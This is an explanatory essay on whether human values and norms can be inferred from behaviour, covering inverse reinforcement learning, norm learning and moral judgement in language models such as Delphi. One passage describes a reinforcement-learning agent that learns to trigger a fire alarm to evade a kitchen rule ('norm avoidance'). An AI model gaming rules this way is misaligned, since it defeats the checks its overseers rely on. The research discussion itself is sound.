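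The trouble arises because the learner attached the 9 to taking the lift, wherever it goes. If the reward function tied the bonus to arriving in the dining room, the bonus would disappear when the dining room moved. So the formula stays harmless in a new building, provided the discount factor doesn't change. But Mrs Bell's behaviour in the old building can't show whether the 9 is for riding the lift or for reaching the dining room.

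Watching Mrs Bell in the new building would help. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant. When a second environment isn't available, economists often assume that they already know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust consider it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict behaviour under new conditions. Mrs Bell's case supports them, since an economist who sets her reward for eating to 0 will wrongly conclude that she loves lifts.

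Machine-learning researchers have tried to separate the reward from the potential automatically. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An agent trained to imitate an expert failed completely, while one trained with a separated reward function learned a new way to crawl. Kang shows that the guarantee behind this method requires four conditions, including that rewards depend only on states. Applying that condition to Mrs Bell means assuming, before looking at the evidence, that she does not enjoy lift rides.

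### A planner and a reward

So far we have assumed that Mrs Bell is rational apart from random mistakes. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and a learner may not know which ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer if it had to learn a person's rationality as well as her values.

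They represent a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her skills and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann also make things easy for the learner, by assuming that it knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation. Even so:

Theorem 1. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

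A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. A person's reward function isn't identifiable from her behaviour if the learner assumes nothing about her planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy (what she does in each situation). One possible planner produces her policy whatever reward function it receives, so even complete knowledge of her behaviour doesn't rule out a single reward function.

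Armstrong and Mindermann present this as an instance of Hume's law. What Mrs Bell wants is presumably a fact about her, so inferring it doesn't obviously involve an "ought". The comparison works better if calling a choice a mistake means that she ought to have chosen differently, given what she values. Separating her aims from her errors would then require a norm of rationality, which her conduct doesn't supply.

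### The daily slice of cake

Suppose Mrs Bell eats a slice of cake every day. Here are three explanations:

- She likes cake and is rational. Eating it has a reward of +1 and skipping it 0, and she takes the action with the higher reward.
- She dislikes cake and always errs. Eating it has a reward of −1 and skipping it 0, and she takes the action with the lower reward.
- She is indifferent and acts from habit. Every reward is 0, and her planner produces the same conduct whatever the rewards are.

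Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs of a planner and a reward function, which they call degenerate, that can be built to produce any policy. In the first, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else, and a greedy planner maximises it. The second reverses the signs of the rewards and has the planner minimise them. In the third, the reward is 0 everywhere and the planner follows the person's policy regardless.

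All three explanations predict the cake with certainty, so another thousand slices would leave the odds between them unchanged. But a care robot has to decide whether to bring the cake or take it away. Its regret is the value lost by following its policy instead of the best one:

| Regret per day if the robot … | She likes cake | She dislikes cake | She is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| brings cake | 0 | 1 | 0 |
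| takes cake away | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| brings cake on alternate days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Mrs Bell's own regret when she eats the cake is the same as in the top row. If she dislikes it, she loses 365 in a year, and nobody could tell from what she does.

No robot can avoid the risk by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Let Reg(π, R) be the regret of the helper's policy π if the true reward function is R. Then, for every π,

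max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In other words, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its policy at least half as bad as the worst possible policy could be, and by Theorem 1 that reward function is compatible with the person's conduct. Bringing cake on alternate days reaches this limit exactly, since its worst regret is 0.5 and the worst in the table is 1. The general proof is short:

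1. Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose policy π′ has it under reward function R.
2. If π falls short of the best policy by at least M/2 under R, the bound holds.
3. If not, π does better than π′ by more than M/2 under R.
4. Reverse the sign of every reward. Now π does worse than π′ by more than M/2, so its regret under −R is greater than M/2.

The bound applies to the worst case. If a robot assigns a probability of 0.01 to "she dislikes cake", its expected regret from bringing cake is only 0.01 a day. Nearly everyone would agree with that estimate, but it has to come from knowledge of people in general, because Mrs Bell's behaviour fits all three explanations equally well.

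Moving the cake to another room could help test some habit explanations, since ordinary habits often break when circumstances change. But the result would not count against the planner in the theorem, which already specifies what she does when the cake moves.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Someone who meets the grue emeralds, or the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, can reply that simpler hypotheses are more probable. "She dislikes cake but always errs" does sound like a needless complication. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply by measuring the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Their argument has four steps:

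1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy with one short instruction, "apply p to R". So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the habit explanation, it only has to say "follow this policy and ignore the rewards".
3. So the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest compatible pairs there are.
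4. The pair that people would find reasonable contains more information than the policy, so it is more complex.

Step 4 is a conjecture, but there is some evidence for it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a buyer has to specify how much of each price was due to bias, and the prices alone don't reveal that. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

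Another of their results doesn't depend on step 4. If (p, R) fits someone's conduct, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Even a small difference in length could matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. A pair that was ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less probable. But which of two opposite pairs is shorter depends on the programming language, for example on whether it has a built-in instruction for maximising or for minimising. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest code, but they would already have to know which pair is correct.

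Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it remains if one also counts how long a program takes to run, or limits the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them, in which Mrs Bell acts from habit in some situations and maximises a made-up reward in others.

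### Whether scientists face the same problem

As the cake example suggests, two accounts of Mrs Bell's values can make the same predictions about her and still imply opposite actions for the robot. This differs from science, where two theories that make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction.

The contrast is too simple as it stands, because causal theories can also agree on every observation so far and recommend opposite actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give an example in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. A medical AI chooses between two treatments, and a patient's blood pressure also affects the result. Two causal models give exactly the same probabilities for blood pressure and outcome under each treatment. The system then meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the better level:

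| Average outcome, from 0 to 1 (higher is better) | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First causal model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second causal model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose, because the data show only that B's advantage over A lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a choice from the system's behaviour. This is more likely if the new condition was already common in the data.

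Doctors could settle the medical question with a trial that gives some patients the second drug and compares the two treatments. Changing Mrs Bell's surroundings could not show which of the three explanations of the cake is right, because all three predict the same behaviour in any surroundings. Two causal theories that predict the same result for every possible intervention never support different advice to a doctor whose aims are fixed, but two accounts of a person's values can predict all the same behaviour and still support different advice to someone trying to help her.

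The three explanations may still differ in other respects. If "she dislikes cake" means that cake makes her feel worse, her mood should provide evidence that her behaviour alone could not. If it implies no difference in any fact about her, the disagreement is about what is good for her, and further facts about her could settle it only with a bridge principle that links such facts to what is good for her.

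### What would break the tie

People interpret one another successfully every day, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their theorems make the task hopeless. They conclude that any successful method must contain what they call normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. There are several candidates for these assumptions.

A learner can add the assumption that people are somewhat rational, meaning that they choose what is better by their own values more often than what is worse. If Mrs Bell is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she eats the cake on any given day with probability 0.73 if she likes it and 0.27 if she dislikes it. If she eats it every day for a week, the odds that she likes it increase by a factor of about 1,100. The assumption is usually a good guide, but it leads the learner to treat every systematic mistake as a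 preference. If Mrs Bell takes a second slice each day because she has forgotten the first, the robot assigns a higher probability each day to her wanting two.

Another source is people's judgements of one another's mistakes, on which they often agree. By Theorem 1, people can't have reached these judgements from conduct alone, so they must share some further assumptions, which a machine might learn from the judgements. Learning them this way assumes that the shared judgements are mostly right. But people don't always agree. Mrs Bell's daughter may think that daily cake is a lapse of self-control, while the staff think it is one of the few pleasures she has left. When psychologists argued with people about a well-known puzzle over risky choices, some changed their minds about which answer was rational.

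Examining an agent's internal mechanisms can distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are very strong, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Instead of folding, she calls, so they compare hands. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, her code might show which explanation is right. It could estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half.

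Reading the code this way assumes that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. This is hard to check in a program and harder in a brain, which has no labels. This reading also assumes that she values whatever the mechanism aims at, but an addict's brain may aim very effectively at something he wishes he didn't want.

The robot could ask Mrs Bell what she wants. Her answer is also behaviour, so a planner that always errs could make her say she likes cake when she doesn't. Taking her at her word assumes that she is mostly sincere and a fair judge of her own good. People have blind spots about their own biases, but asking is still likely to help, because what makes someone eat from habit often won't affect what she says about it. If she says every evening that she wishes the staff would stop bringing cake, the robot has a reason to doubt what it inferred from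 her eating.

### When the model of a person is slightly wrong

These assumptions need only be roughly right if small errors in them lead to only small errors in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2024) examined whether this is so in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders.

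A wrong value of β is harmless, because the learner still ranks policies correctly. But a mistake about the discount factor or about what each action leads to, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. Shaping explains why. Suppose two reward functions differ by a potential of a million for some state. They predict the same conduct only because the bonus and the repayment cancel. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and the true one is 0.91, then 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 is left over, which may be far more than anything the person actually cares about.

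The learner also has to estimate how often a person takes each action, and a tiny error in that estimate can reverse the inferred values. With β = 1, someone who likes cake by 0.001 eats it 50.025% of the time, and someone who dislikes it by 0.001 eats it 49.975% of the time, yet the distance between their reward functions is 1, the maximum. The harm in this example is small, since a robot that confused the two people would reduce either person's reward by only 0.001 a day.

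All these results concern the worst case, so they show that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee nearly correct values, but not how often the inferred values are badly wrong. Skalse and Abate note that excluding implausible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, if one could be sure the true one wasn't among them. They also cite experiments in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors that shrank as the models improved.

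Methods for inferring values are especially likely to be wrong about discounting. Most assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight is 1/(1 + kt), fits people's behaviour better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym, with k = 1. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits a step after that has a reward of 30. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once she has joined, she values exercising for the benefits at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home.

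What she does depends on how she handles the conflict, even though her reward function is the same in each case. A resolute person joins and exercises. A naïve person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she wouldn't exercise, so she never joins.

Skalse and Abate proved that a learner can have the right behavioural model and unlimited data and still be unable to tell which policy would be best under exponential discounting. In nearly every environment that always ends within a fixed number of steps, for any reward function there is another that predicts the same behaviour but has a different best policy under such discounting. The only exception is when the discount factor γ equals the ratio of the person's first two weights, which is 0.5 in the gym example, and even then the learner fails in some environments. A helper therefore can't calculate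 from the woman's behaviour how to judge the gym at a steadier discount rate than hers. Whether it should use a steadier rate, and so perhaps favour her decision to join over her decision to go home, is a normative question in any case.

### Inferring beliefs as well

What people do also depends on what they believe. Mrs Bell may eat the cake because she thinks it is sugar-free. Rawat and Rust explain that without further restrictions, behaviour determines neither beliefs nor preferences. With ten states and three actions, a policy that assigns a probability to each action contains 20 independent numbers, while beliefs about where each action leads can contain 270, not counting rewards.

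Economists usually fix the beliefs by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. In some settings it makes more sense to fix the preferences. Anderson and colleagues (2025), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied professional tennis players. They could reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward at 1 for winning it and 0 otherwise. With some limits on the form the beliefs could take, they could then infer from the directions of the serves how players thought each serve would affect their chances of winning.

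Rawat and Rust report results from 2021 and 2026 showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every combination of beliefs and preferences that fits the data. An insurer or a tax office may need only these predictions, in which case it doesn't have to determine which combination is correct.

Suppose a care robot is trying to learn Mrs Bell's preferences from her choice of a sugary cake. If she wrongly thinks the cake is sugar-free, a robot that assumes rational expectations (roughly, that her beliefs are accurate) would take her mistake for a taste for sugary cake. Nor can the robot treat her preferences as known, since it is trying to learn them. It could start by asking her what she thinks is in the cake. She may not answer accurately, but if she says it is sugar-free, the robot can at least compare her answer with the label.

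## Inferring rules from conduct, punishment and instruction

A care robot that can't tell what Mrs Bell wants from how she eats may still be able to learn the rules of the home she lives in. People not only follow rules but also state them and punish violations, so the robot has more evidence than conduct alone.

### Why a theft doesn't refute "do not steal"

A norm is a standard for conduct and not a prediction of it, so a theft doesn't refute "do not steal" the way a single black swan refutes "all swans are white". Because people break most rules at some point, a learner who gave up every rule at the first violation would end up with hardly any.

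She can do better by treating "the home has a rule against this" as a hypothesis about how likely residents are to comply and how likely someone is to object when they don't. Suppose residents keep their biscuits in a shared cupboard. If there is a rule against taking other people's biscuits, residents take one on 5% of visits to the cupboard and are rebuked 50% of the times they do. If there is no rule, they take one on 30% of visits and are rebuked 5% of the times they do, perhaps because someone is in a bad mood.

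| What the learner sees | Probability if there is a rule | Probability if there isn't | The odds of a rule are multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident leaves the biscuits alone | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| A resident takes one and gets a rebuke | 0.025 | 0.015 | 1.67 |
| A resident takes one and nobody objects | 0.025 | 0.285 | 0.09 |

A theft that draws a rebuke therefore raises the probability of the rule more than one resident leaving the biscuits alone does. A theft that nobody minds lowers it a lot, but eight residents leaving the biscuits alone offset that drop.

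A group can hold a rule that most of its members break, as often happens with speed limits. A factual generalization can also survive exceptions, since one black swan doesn't refute "most swans are white", but that claim is false if most swans are black. An observer can learn a widely broken rule from how people react to violations, even when counting the violations would hide it.

Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast argue that legal order can work without a central enforcer if people share a classification of conduct as wrongful or not, and ordinary people back it with sanctions. On this account, the learner has to work out which conduct counts as wrongful. Each sanction labels one act as wrongful, but the person imposing it may be mistaken, and other wrongful acts may go unpunished because the people who could sanction them are lenient or absent.

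Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that penalising the learner itself can shape its behaviour in complex surroundings but does not guarantee what it learns. Suppose robots may enter the kitchen at mealtimes only when the fire alarm is ringing. A robot that loses points for each violation might learn to set off the alarm. Alcaraz calls this kind of behaviour norm avoidance.

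### The size principle

A rebuke shows that someone did wrong, but often not what the rule is. Suppose the newcomer sees staff reprimand three residents for entering the kitchen, each time during the four hours a day when meals are served. The rule could be "never enter the kitchen" or "don't enter at mealtimes". If reprimands are equally likely at any forbidden hour, each one falls at a mealtime with probability 4/24 under the broad rule and 1 under the narrow one. Three reprimands at mealtimes therefore favour the narrow rule by (24/4)³, or 216 to 1. Even if she first thought the broad rule twenty times more probable, she should now prefer the narrow one by about 11 to 1.

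According to the size principle, when several hypotheses fit the examples, each new example favours the one that covers the fewest cases. Psychologists also use this principle to explain other kinds of learning. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* describes a model of how infants learn patterns in three-syllable strings. If there are ten possible syllables, 100 strings end in "di" and 100 begin with the same syllable twice, but only ten do both. An infant who hears only strings that do both should expect the two features together.

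The figure of 216 depends heavily on how the examples arise. If residents make 90% of their kitchen visits at mealtimes, when they are hungry, most reprimands under the broad rule would also come at mealtimes. The three reprimands would then favour the narrow rule by only (1/0.9)³, or about 1.4 to 1.

### Do people learn moral rules this way?

Most moral rules forbid doing something but not letting it happen. Someone who walks past a shoplifter has not broken the rule against stealing. One explanation is that this distinction comes from emotional reactions. John Mikhail, drawing an analogy with Noam Chomsky's linguistics, argues instead that people are born with a moral grammar that contains it. Nativists like Mikhail point out that three-year-olds already have a subtle grasp of rules, although parents seldom explain them and mostly say "no!" or "don't!".

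Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) propose in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that children could use the size principle to infer the distinction between causing something and letting it happen. The rule "don't cause this" covers fewer cases than "don't cause this or let it happen". If half the violations of the broader rule would be cases of letting it happen, five observed violations that all involve causing it favour the narrower rule by 2⁵, or 32 to 1.

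But after a single violation in which someone brought about an outcome on purpose, their participants inferred that the rule did not cover allowing it. With the numbers above, one example favours the narrower rule by just 2 to 1, so people seem to have expected such a rule from the start. This seems to support the nativists. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, answer that the expectation could be learned. People mostly encounter rules about acts, so they may form an "overhypothesis", a belief about what rules in general are like. In one of their experiments, people who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing one. The result shows that experience can change the expectation, but not that experience created it, because people could also revise an expectation they were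 born with.

Learners must also work out whom a rule applies to. Some psychologists think children automatically tie rules to groups. In the studies behind this view, children hear that imaginary creatures called Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, and most say it is "not okay" for a Glerk to eat red berries. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use statistical evidence instead. They showed 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight violations of a new rule by members of one of two unfamiliar groups, then asked whether the rule applied to the other group. If the groups are the same size and the rule binds everyone, the probability that four randomly drawn violators all come from a given group is 1/16, so seeing four from one group suggests that the rule applies only to that group.

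Adults and seven- and eight-year-olds adjusted their answers to the evidence in roughly this way. Five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless of the evidence. Both adults and children inferred rules for everyone more often than a Bayesian model with no initial bias did. This counts against an automatic tendency to confine rules to groups, at least when learners see individual violations and don't hear general statements about Hibbles. The results give weaker support to the claim that young children learn their first rules from statistics, because the youngest children tested used them least.

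On the statistical account, too, learners must start with some structure. A child can't favour "don't cause this" over "don't allow this" unless she can already distinguish causing from allowing. Nativists and their critics therefore agree that learners start with some structure, but disagree about whether any of it is specifically moral.

Examples can also shape what a learner concludes about acts that no rule mentions. A child whose parents teach only by prohibitions ("don't play in the living room") can reasonably assume that she may play anywhere else. If they taught only by permissions ("you may play in the garden"), it would be more reasonable for her to assume that she may not play anywhere else. In *Rational rules*, Nichols offers a statistical explanation of this kind for the common belief that people may do whatever nobody has forbidden.

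### Finding rules in what people avoid

A machine that watches well-behaved people sees few violations and few sanctions. It can still look for things they could have done and didn't. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, describe a program that does this in three steps:

1. It works out the goal behind a series of actions, such as travelling from Aberdeen to Paris.
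2. It generates the other plans that would have reached the same goal.
3. It marks as possibly forbidden whatever those plans include and the travellers always avoid, such as changing in London, and as possibly obligatory whatever the travellers always do.

In the basic version, one traveller who skips an obligatory step removes that obligation from the list for good. A second version counts the cases for and against each norm and keeps those whose ratio exceeds a threshold. Both versions also confuse norms with convenience, because travellers may avoid a road that is full of potholes but not forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi mention an unpublished trial on a simulated road network, in which the method found the norms when every driver obeyed them. They had not yet evaluated the full method in detail.

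Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, replaced counting with Bayesian inference. Their simulated agents pick apples beside a river that gradually fills with dirt, which slows the growth of new apples. A newcomer watches three experienced agents who follow five rules: two prohibitions and three obligations. One rule prohibits taking apples from other agents' land, and another obliges cleaners to clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted. The newcomer considers 68 possible rules. For each, it calculates how probable the others' actions would be if they knew that rule and took it into account while pursuing their own interests. If an agent passes ripe apples on a neighbour's land, a rule against taking them would explain why it gave up the reward.

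The newcomer became confident of most of the five rules within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error from sanctions can need millions. On average it accepted 83% of the rules in force, but it also accepted many that weren't. Only 32% of its accepted rules were in force, or about four out of thirteen. Longer observation didn't help, since the figure had been 47% a quarter of the way through.

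Some of the extra rules came from coincidences in the environment. The newcomer came to believe that moving was banned when the river was more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning meant that nobody ever moved in such conditions. Others were harmless, since a duty to clean at 30% pollution implies a duty to clean at 40%. The program updated each rule separately, so accepting one rule didn't lead it to discount others that explained the same behaviour.

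Obligations were harder to detect than prohibitions. Any agent can show at any moment that it respects a ban on taking a neighbour's apples, but only cleaners can show that they have a duty to clean, and only when the river is dirty. Obligations also take time to fulfil, and attempts can fail. Farmers had to chase cleaners to pay them and often didn't catch them. The newcomer took these failed attempts as evidence that no duty existed, so its confidence that farmers had a duty to pay averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps. When Oldenburg and Tan replaced old agents with novices over several generations, a ban on picking too many apples survived even if each agent lived for just 50 steps, but obligations died out even with lifetimes of 600. This was partly because the agents were designed to choose afresh every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through.

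In another experiment, three novices started with no rules and nobody to learn from. Each assumed that the others were following a shared set of norms, tried out possible rules, and took the others' attempts as evidence of those norms. They converged on common rules, many of which served no purpose. Unlike a false belief about the color of swans, a false belief that a group shares a rule may become true because all its members hold it.

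### Where the examples run out

*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) examines how learned rules carry over to new situations. Simulated drivers approach a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. A hidden norm allows them to enter only when the light is green, no emergency vehicle is nearby and no pedestrian is within three metres. The training data came from 300 drivers who always obeyed the norm. Pedestrians there crossed only when the light was red for cars, so about 81 of the 216 possible situations never came up, including every one with a green light and a pedestrian close by.

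Sulc compared four models. The first permits exactly the moves it has seen. The second is a neural network trained on the same examples. The third adds a written rule, "never be on the crossing with a pedestrian on it", as a filter on the network's output. The fourth uses the written rule during training, together with the principle that some move is always permitted, which is axiom D of standard deontic logic. In situations like those in the data, all four caught the violations. In the new situations they differed:

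| Model | Caught: entering with a pedestrian on the crossing | Caught: entering with a pedestrian 1–2 m away | Wrongly flagged: lawful waiting at green | Wrongly flagged: law-abiding drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits only observed moves | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Network, examples only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Network with the rule as a filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Network trained with the rule and axiom D | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

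The network trained on examples alone learned close to the opposite of the norm. The drivers in its training data always went on green, so it classed driving at a pedestrian on the crossing as allowed and waiting as not allowed. Axiom D helped the fourth model because the written rule forbade entering when someone was on the crossing, so waiting was the only move that could be permitted. The 29% figure is uncertain because results varied widely over five runs, and Sulc presents the study as an illustration, not a benchmark. Still, the drivers in the data never broke the norm, so bad examples can't explain the errors.

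None of the models learned that the norm also allows drivers to wait at green when a pedestrian is further away, because no driver did this. Conduct doesn't show permissions that nobody uses, so a learner has to get them from a general principle or be told about them.

### Combining what people say

Instruction can fill such gaps, but it is often unclear whether an instruction is advice or a rule. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) points out that "Don't approach rattlesnakes" is advice, while "Don't hit your brother" states a rule. A learner who hears "Don't dax!" and doesn't know the word "dax" can't tell which it is. If learners tend to interpret such instructions as rules, advice can become a norm as they pass it on.

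Olson has a method for combining statements from several speakers who may be ambiguous or insincere. Suppose a learner wants to know whether an imaginary people, the Flarps, think one must wear shoes in public. Karli, talking freely in a library, says that you don't have to. Her remark leaves open whether shoes are optional or forbidden. Demarcus shouts "put on shoes!" while his boss is watching. The learner judges that Karli's statement reveals her real opinion with probability 0.9 and that Demarcus's does with probability 0.3. Otherwise the statement counts as no evidence at all. Multiplying gives four cases:

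| | Demarcus means it (0.3) | His statement is no evidence (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Karli means it (0.9) | 0.27: contradiction | 0.63: shoes are not required |
| Her statement is no evidence (0.1) | 0.03: shoes are required | 0.07: undecided |

Olson discards the contradictory case and divides the others by the remaining 0.73, which gives 0.863 for "not required", 0.041 for "required" and 0.096 undecided. The support for "not required" therefore lies between 0.863 and 0.959, depending on how much of the undecided part is added to it. The midpoint is above 0.9, a threshold that Olson admits is arbitrary, so the learner concludes that the Flarps don't require shoes.

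This approach uses belief functions, which need no prior and can give weight to a set of answers without dividing that weight among them. The result here differs modestly from that of Bayes' rule. With a prior that treats "required", "optional" and "forbidden" as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives "not required" a probability of 0.93, which is within Olson's range.

Two features of the method are more doubtful. Discarding the contradictory case assumes that Karli and Demarcus can't both be sincere, but members of a group sometimes disagree, in which case the Flarps may have no common rule. The learner also needs a basis for the 0.9 and the 0.3. Olson suggests that people ask themselves how often they would speak their own minds in the same situation, but acknowledges that a machine with no such experience would have no basis for these estimates.

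### The inverted world

The method shows what the Flarps believe, but a learner that simply adopts their beliefs will also adopt their mistakes. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, was posting racist messages within a day. Olson argues that any purely data-driven learner has the same weakness, even when its teachers happen to be right:

1. Suppose a learner adopts whatever norms its teachers state, and that they correctly teach it not to harm people.
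2. The teachers could easily have been different people, or have been joking or tired, and have taught it that harming people is fine.
3. It would then have believed that.
4. So it is right only by luck, and a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge.

The argument assumes that there are objective moral truths. It also seems to apply to facts. Olson gives the example of Gullible Joe, who believes his friends when they tell him the moon is made of cheese. But Joe could check by examining the moon. Olson thinks nobody can check a norm by looking, and that only a more basic norm can support it. Unless the chain of support goes on forever, it has to end in moral axioms.

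Olson therefore gave a program seven axioms. Six forbid harming people, lying, breaking agreements, acting unfairly, restricting people's freedom and depriving them of necessities. The seventh requires helping. The program first tries to derive a verdict from the axioms and its knowledge of the world, for example that drunk driving is wrong because it harms people. It adopts the community's norm only if it can't derive a verdict.

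To test this, Olson took 109 descriptions of wrongdoing from psychologists' studies of moral judgement. Thirty-four described moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and 75 described breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers. In a normal world, where the community taught the usual norms, the program gave the expected answer to all 109 with or without the axioms. In an "inverted world", the community taught the reverse of each norm, including that one ought to hit people.

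| In the inverted world | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions judged correctly | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral obligations judged correctly | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Local conventions adopted | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The program rejected only one convention, talking back to a teacher, which it classed as harm. It failed on obligations for a logical reason. A ban on harming covers hitting, because hitting is a kind of harming, but a general duty to help doesn't imply a duty to help a particular injured stranger, because that is only one way of helping.

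The test shows that fixed axioms can override bad teaching while still letting the program learn harmless customs. It is poor evidence that the axioms are correct. Olson added 120 facts and 20 rules to the program's knowledge and, where the psychological studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, chose the label that agreed with the axioms. Olson also points out that the ban on harming forbids a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient.

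One reply to the argument from luck is that the axioms come from people too. If the designers had grown up in the inverted world, they might have written "harming is obligatory", and the program would have rejected good advice from everyone else. Olson says this objection may be countered but perhaps not defeated. A short list of abstract principles is easier to scrutinise than millions of remarks, and the designers can try to set aside their own position in society when writing it. This is a good reason to trust them more than a crowd on Twitter. But the program still depends on having the right teachers, even if there are fewer of them and they teach it only once.

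### Taking moral claims on trust

Philosophers disagree about whether people should settle moral questions by taking someone's word. Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat. A reliable friend tells her that eating it is wrong, and she believes this solely on the friend's word. Many people find this odd, although they would not find it odd if she took the friend's word for the time of a train.

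Hills's explanation is that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. She can't explain it or work out whether the same goes for fish or leather. Sarah McGrath instead stresses that we can't check a moral adviser's record without relying on our own moral opinions.

Defenders of moral testimony, such as David Enoch and Paulina Sliwa, reply that people often ask friends for moral advice and are right to. If Eleanor has good reason to think her friend judges such matters better than she does, relying on her own opinion makes her more likely to do wrong, and others would suffer the consequences.

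The defenders seem right about beginners. A small child or a new robot that accepted no moral claim until it understood the reasons would do a lot of damage in the meantime. Hills's point matters more later, when the learner meets cases its teachers never mentioned. McGrath's problem is harder to avoid, because the learner has to decide whom to trust. Karli's 0.9 measures how likely she is to say what she believes. That is enough to find out what the Flarps think about shoes, but to find out whether one ought to wear them, the learner would also need to know how likely Karli is to be right.

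## How well language models learn and apply norms

Language models learn from text full of people telling one another what to do. A model that controls a robot in a care home may therefore have learned that pushing into a queue is rude before the robot meets any residents. It could still misapply a written rule in a particular case, or miss a queueing rule unique to that home. Researchers have tested how well models recall familiar norms, reason with obligations and pick up new norms from a community, and found that models are much better at recall than at the other two.

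### Recalling norms found in text

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a moral question-answering system called Delphi online. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made by crowdworkers and compiled from existing datasets. Delphi answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong. On examples outside its training data, it gave the expected judgement 92.8% of the time, while GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, did so 60.2% of the time.

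GPT-4 later reached 79.5%, as Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. But GPT-3 rose to 82.8% once its prompt included some examples, so much of its original shortfall probably came from a prompt that didn't show the expected kind of answer.

The public soon found flaws in Delphi's judgments. According to the Carnegie Council, Delphi labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay but spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also got it to produce racist and sexist statements, and within days a disclaimer appeared on the website.

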